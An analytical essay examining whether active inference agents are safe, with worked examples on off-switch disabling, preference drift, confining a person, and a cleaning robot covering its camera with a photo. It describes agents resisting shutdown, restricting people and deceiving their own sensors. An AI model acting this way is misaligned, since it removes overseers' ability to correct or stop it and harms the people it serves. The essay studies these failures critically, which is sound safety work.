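Suppose an agent can either leave its off-switch alone or disable it. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 0.5 chance that the operator will turn it off. If it disables the switch, there is none. Suppose also that the outcome reveals what the operator decided, so there is no ambiguity, and the agent's score is just the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. For an agent with a preferred probability of 0.01 on "off":

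leave it alone: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits

disable it: log₂(1/0.99) = 0.01 bits

This agent therefore disables the switch. The table compares it with two others.

| Preferred probability of "off" | Divergence if it leaves the switch alone | Divergence if it disables the switch | Expected surprise if it leaves the switch alone | Expected surprise if it disables the switch |
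|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent with a preference of 0.5 leaves the switch alone, although it has the same beliefs and decision rule as the agent that disables the switch. The choice also depends on the form of the objective. If the agents minimized only expected surprise relative to their preferences and ignored information gain, the agent with a preference of 0.5 would be indifferent, and the one with 0.3 would disable the switch. The two objectives differ by the 1 bit of information that an agent gains by learning what the operator decided.

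The agent with a preference of 0.3 is less safe than it looks. Suppose the operator sees it do something alarming, and the chance of a shutdown rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Leaving the switch alone now scores 1.15 bits, while disabling it still scores 0.51. The agent chooses the option with the lower score, so it disables the switch when the operator is likely to need it.

A preference of 0.5 doesn't make the agent obedient either. If the operator didn't intend to turn it off, leaving the switch alone would score 1 bit, and the agent could lower that to zero by turning itself off half the time.

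A better preference would depend on what the operator asks for. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes such conditional preferences from unconditional ones, and argues that an agent that cares about human preferences won't be indifferent between following a shutdown order and evading it. In the example, a designer could give a preferred probability of 0.49 to "asked to stop, and off", 0.49 to "not asked, and on", and 0.01 to each mismatch. Leaving the switch alone then scores 0.03 bits and disabling it 2.84. If the chance of a request rises to 0.9, the scores are 0.56 and 5.61, so the agent still leaves the switch alone. Because 0.56 is worse than 0.03, however, it would have a slight reason to talk the operator out of asking. This agent is much safer, entirely because its preferences are different.

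An agent can also defer to its operator without having any preference about being off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the agent knows that its estimate of what people value may be wrong. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and the operator knows which. On average, going ahead is worth 0 and letting the operator stop a bad plan is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps the switch working.

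*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) suggests that active inference has an advantage here, because a standard reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about its own reward function. But an active inference agent with a fixed C matrix can't resolve doubts about C either. In both frameworks, the designer has to make the agent uncertain about what people want and let it learn from them.

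Even then, the result is fragile. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An agent that starts with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality may also resist shutdown.

Designers could instead leave shutdown out of the agent's model, an approach that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls "ignorance". An agent that plans as if nobody will ever turn it off has no reason to prevent shutdown. But this ignorance may be hard to maintain in a capable agent that learns about its surroundings.

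### Matching a distribution instead of maximizing

The claim about goals that the agent can fully meet has some mathematical support. A reward that rises by one unit for every paper clip, without limit, has no equivalent set of preferred probabilities, because the weights would add up to infinity. A designer who writes preferences therefore has to end the list of outcomes somewhere, which makes the agent's goal finite, but how large it is depends on the list. If the list runs up to a thousand clips, and each extra clip doubles the weight, then a thousand clips will have a preferred probability of about one half.

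Matching a distribution also removes the pressure to make success certain. Suppose a delivery agent's preferred distribution gives each parcel a 0.9 probability of arriving on time. If nine parcels in ten arrive on time, the divergence is zero. Guaranteeing that every parcel is on time would raise it to 0.15 bits, so the agent has no reason to commandeer extra vans for the last tenth. An agent that maximized expected reward would keep trying to improve its record. This is an advantage, because much of the worry about powerful maximizers is that they would go to extremes for small gains in certainty.

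The agent also aims to produce bad outcomes as often as its preferences specify. If "spill" has a preferred probability of 0.01, then spilling something one time in a hundred gives a divergence of zero, while never spilling anything gives 0.01 bits. Setting the probability to zero isn't practical, because every plan with any chance of a spill would then score infinity, and the agent couldn't rank those plans. In their synthesis of active inference for discrete states, Da Costa and colleagues allow only probabilities above zero.

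The same difficulty affects the most developed proposal for a safe agent. In their paper on alignment, Da Costa and colleagues sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm. They measure harm to a person by that person's surprise, which is how improbable an experience is under the person's own model. The robot acts to match a preferred distribution over harm, which they suggest should fall off exponentially as harm increases.

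Suppose harm comes in levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, with preferred probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A robot that could guarantee level 0 would diverge from this distribution by 1 bit if it did so. It would reduce the divergence to zero by letting a quarter of cases reach level 1, an eighth reach level 2, and so on. A steeper distribution would shrink this effect. A designer could avoid it by having the robot minimize expected harm, but then the robot would no longer be matching a distribution.

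### Caution in the laboratory

*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) illustrates the claim about caution with an automated laboratory assistant. While preparing an enzyme test, the assistant sees an indicator turn yellow, a sign of unexpected acid. A program rewarded only for finishing quickly might pour in concentrated base and splash corrosive liquid. Wen's assistant has preferences such as "avoid spills" in its C matrix. Its expected free energy is 0.2 for measuring the acidity and then adding base carefully, 0.4 for asking a human and 0.6 for adding base immediately, so it measures first.

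These numbers illustrate a conceptual proposal and aren't results from a working program. Wen objects that reward designers have to anticipate every hazard and add a penalty for it, but someone also had to anticipate spills to put "avoid spills" in the C matrix. The assistant also rates asking a human worse than acting alone.

A simpler version of the case shows where the caution comes from. Adding the base all at once gives a fast finish with probability 0.9 and a spill with probability 0.1, depending on the acid's strength. Adding it gradually always gives a slow finish. The preferred probability of a fast finish is 0.7, and the designer divides the remaining 0.3 between a spill and a slow finish.

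| Preferred probability of a spill | Base at once, expected surprise | Base at once, expected free energy | Base gradually, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 1.79 |
| 0.0001 | 1.79 | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| 0.000001 | 2.46 | 1.99 | 1.74 |

An agent that minimizes expected free energy pours the base into the acid unless the designer gives spills an extremely low preferred probability. When that probability is one in 10,000, the agent is less careful than one that only minimizes expected surprise, because it also counts learning the acid's strength in favor of pouring. Minimizing only expected surprise is the same as maximizing a reward equal to the logarithm of each outcome's preferred probability.

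If a meter could safely reveal the same fact, a curious agent would favor measuring first, as in Wen's story. So information seeking makes an agent careful when it has a safe way to find out, but can make it reckless when the dangerous plan is the informative one. Rare accidents count heavily because of the logarithm, which a reward function can also include.

### What inspection and curiosity add

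*Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for inspection. It describes a chain from the agent's beliefs through its preferences to its choice of plan and its action, and an observer can examine every link. The rule for choosing plans never changes, so unexpected behavior must come from a mistaken belief, an unusual preference or a wrong assumption in the agent's model.

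This would help investigators after an accident, and it might let them catch a bad preference beforehand. It also means that an agent can work perfectly and still be harmful. Finding 0.01 beside "off" is useful to an inspector only if they understand what the agent will do with that number. In the off-switch example, this depended on how likely the operator was to intervene and on whether the agent valued information.

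Anyone assessing whether an active inference agent is safe needs to examine its beliefs as closely as its preferences. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), which isn't about active inference, proves that flattery and deception can be rational for an agent whose model of the world is wrong, and that adjusting the agent's rewards may not eliminate them. The paper recommends designing the agent's priors so that it can't represent unsafe beliefs. An auditor who read only the C matrix, which encodes an active inference agent's preferences, would miss this kind of fault.

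Wen concedes in the paper on safer AGI that numerical preference matrices in complex environments are "no more transparent than neural network weights". Wen proposes having language models write an agent's beliefs and preferences in ordinary language. This could make them much easier to read, but a system can produce safe-sounding sentences that have little to do with its behavior. Wen raises that objection against a rival approach, and lists the assumption that language brings transparency as one of the proposal's uncertainties.

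Curiosity also tends to increase an agent's control over its surroundings, which bears on safety. Wilson and colleagues demonstrate this with a T-shaped maze that has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. An agent that enters either arm can't get out, but it can first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. They measure "empowerment", how far the agent's choice of action can determine its next observation.

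At the start, empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can't distinguish the results of going left from those of going right. In either arm it is 0 bits, because nothing the agent does makes a difference. After the cue it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because all three actions have distinct results. The agent visits the cue to get information, and it gains control without having a separate reward for control.

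Wilson and colleagues conclude from this that physical restrictions work for agents without empowerment, but that people will have to govern highly empowered agents by influencing their preferences. The maze supports the link between information and control but doesn't test any method of governance. If the conclusion is right, mistakes in an agent's preferences will matter most when other safeguards have stopped working.

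### People as a source of surprise

The survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) explains that an active inference robot acts to make the world more predictable. People are among the least predictable things an agent will meet. A robot could make them more predictable by learning more about them, but also by limiting what they can do, as SMiRL did with its butterflies.

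Suppose a household robot looks after someone who moves at random among four rooms. The robot's preferred distribution assigns probability 0.4 to seeing the person in the kitchen and 0.2 to seeing them in each of the other three rooms. The robot can leave the doors open or lock the person in the kitchen.

If the robot's model treats the person's movements as noise, leaving the doors open scores 2.07 bits and locking them scores 1.32. The robot chooses the lower score, so it locks them. If the model instead treats the person's location as a hidden state worth finding out, each look provides 2 bits of information, which lowers the score for open doors to 0.07 bits, and the person stays free. The robot's preferences are the same in both cases, so an auditor would also have to know how its model represents people.

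Friston and colleagues accept that an agent of this kind makes its world "as predictable as possible", but expect it to do so through communication. Agents that share a model can predict one another without restricting one another. Friston and colleagues also want a network of these agents to protect people's individuality, and they warn against eliminating a healthy diversity of perspectives. That is a reasonable aim for designers, but a shared model doesn't guarantee it, since jailers and prisoners can predict one another very well.

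In the alignment paper, Da Costa and colleagues propose making the person's well-being one of the robot's preferences. But they equate harm with the person's surprise, so the dark room problem returns with the person in the room. A robot that estimated the person's expectations from a tally of recent experience would protect them by keeping their life uneventful. If it correctly inferred that the person expects company and fresh air, it would let them out. The robot could also reduce the person's surprise by teaching them to expect less. By this definition of harm, a prisoner who had got used to captivity would count as less harmed than one who hadn't.

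Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge several of these dangers. They say that empathy doesn't guarantee benevolence, because an agent can use its understanding of people to manipulate them. Even a benevolent agent, they say, might deceive people or override their explicit orders if it judged that they would be better off. They suggest limiting such an agent's power to intervene until it understands people well enough. This is sensible, but it's an external safeguard that could be applied to any other kind of agent too.

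### Preferences that change with experience

A safe preference may not stay safe if the agent learns its preferences from experience. Suppose the agent with the off-switch starts with one imaginary observation of "on" and one of "off", so its preferred probability of "off" is 1/2. It then adds each new observation to these counts, like the agents that learned to prefer the hole in the frozen lake. Each hour of normal work adds one to "on", but "off" never gains a count because the agent observes nothing while it is off. Its preferred probability of "off" therefore keeps falling as it works.

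After three hours, the preferred probability of "off" is 1/5, and the agent is indifferent between leaving the switch alone and disabling it. After four hours, that probability falls to 1/6, and the agent disables the switch if it still expects a 0.5 chance of shutdown. The agent acquired a preference for staying on, although nobody gave it one, because it could learn only from the hours when it was on.

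Some supporters predict something similar. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that a robot built to prevent harm might learn to protect its own existence, because it has to exist to help anyone, though they intend it to do so only when this doesn't conflict with people's well-being. Wen expects self-preservation to emerge from minimizing free energy and recommends watching for "survival strategies" in agents that are due for replacement. These predictions fit poorly with the idea that minimizing surprise makes an agent easy to correct, since an agent can also avoid the surprise of a correction by preventing it.

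Fixing the preferences would prevent drift, but the agent then couldn't adapt when people changed their minds. Wen makes this complaint about fixed reward functions, but also concedes that agents that form their own objectives raise alignment concerns that call for gradual deployment and careful monitoring. An agent's goals can conflict with its user's even without learning. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* gives the example of a vehicle that has to keep itself stable, which can interfere with what its user wants.

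### Altered inputs

The friends who told Friston that they should close their eyes had found the easiest way to reduce surprise, by changing their input instead of the world. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the general problem in 2011 by imagining a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that a prediction-seeking agent would use the box to feed itself predictable data, but a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid it because it can't learn about the world from invented data.

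An active inference agent can prefer fooling its own sensors to doing its task. Suppose a cleaning robot is built to prefer seeing a clean room with probability 0.95. Cleaning works 80% of the time, and the camera shows whether it has worked. The robot could also tape a photograph of a clean room over the lens. The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is 0.20 bits for cleaning and 0.07 for the photograph, so it uses the photograph. The figure for cleaning already includes credit for the information it brings, so curiosity isn't enough to prevent the deception in this case.

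The result changes if the designer writes the preferences over the state of the room instead of what the camera shows. The robot's model predicts that the photograph will leave the room dirty, so the photograph plan now scores 4.32 bits, while cleaning still scores 0.20. The version of expected free energy in both 2024 papers by Da Costa and others compares hidden states in this way, which gives supporters a good answer to the simplest form of the problem.

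This protection works only if the robot's model represents the difference between a clean room and a picture of one, and continues to do so as it learns. The protection isn't special to active inference, because reinforcement learning programs can also have rewards that depend on the estimated state of the world.

### Whether a passive agent is safe

An agent that stayed in its dark room might seem safe because it does nothing. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* defines an agent as aligned with someone if it behaves as that person's model says it should, and notes that even a rock at rest would qualify. The rock would not be helpful, so Da Costa and colleagues go on to look for more specific principles.

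*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) observes that an agent altered to have no preferences won't resist shutdown. It also says that an agent that prefers being shut down can probably do only limited damage. Both agents would be easy to stop, but it would be hard to get much work out of them.

An agent that prefers a quiet life is different, because it has a reason to resist being disturbed. Suppose it assigns a preferred probability of 0.99 to "dark" and 0.01 to "light", and there is a 0.5 chance that a cleaner will come in and turn on the lamp. The agent can do nothing or jam the door. The numbers are the same as in the off-switch example. Doing nothing scores 2.33 bits and jamming the door scores 0.01, so the agent picks the lower score and jams the door. It had been passive only because nobody had disturbed it, so watching it for a year in an empty building would have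 given no warning that it would do this.

Inaction can also do harm directly, which Asimov's First Law forbids. A program that controls a patient's oxygen supply is dangerous if it does nothing when the pressure drops. To be useful, it needs a strong preference for normal oxygen levels, and its designer then has to decide how to weigh that preference against a nurse's order to switch the program off.
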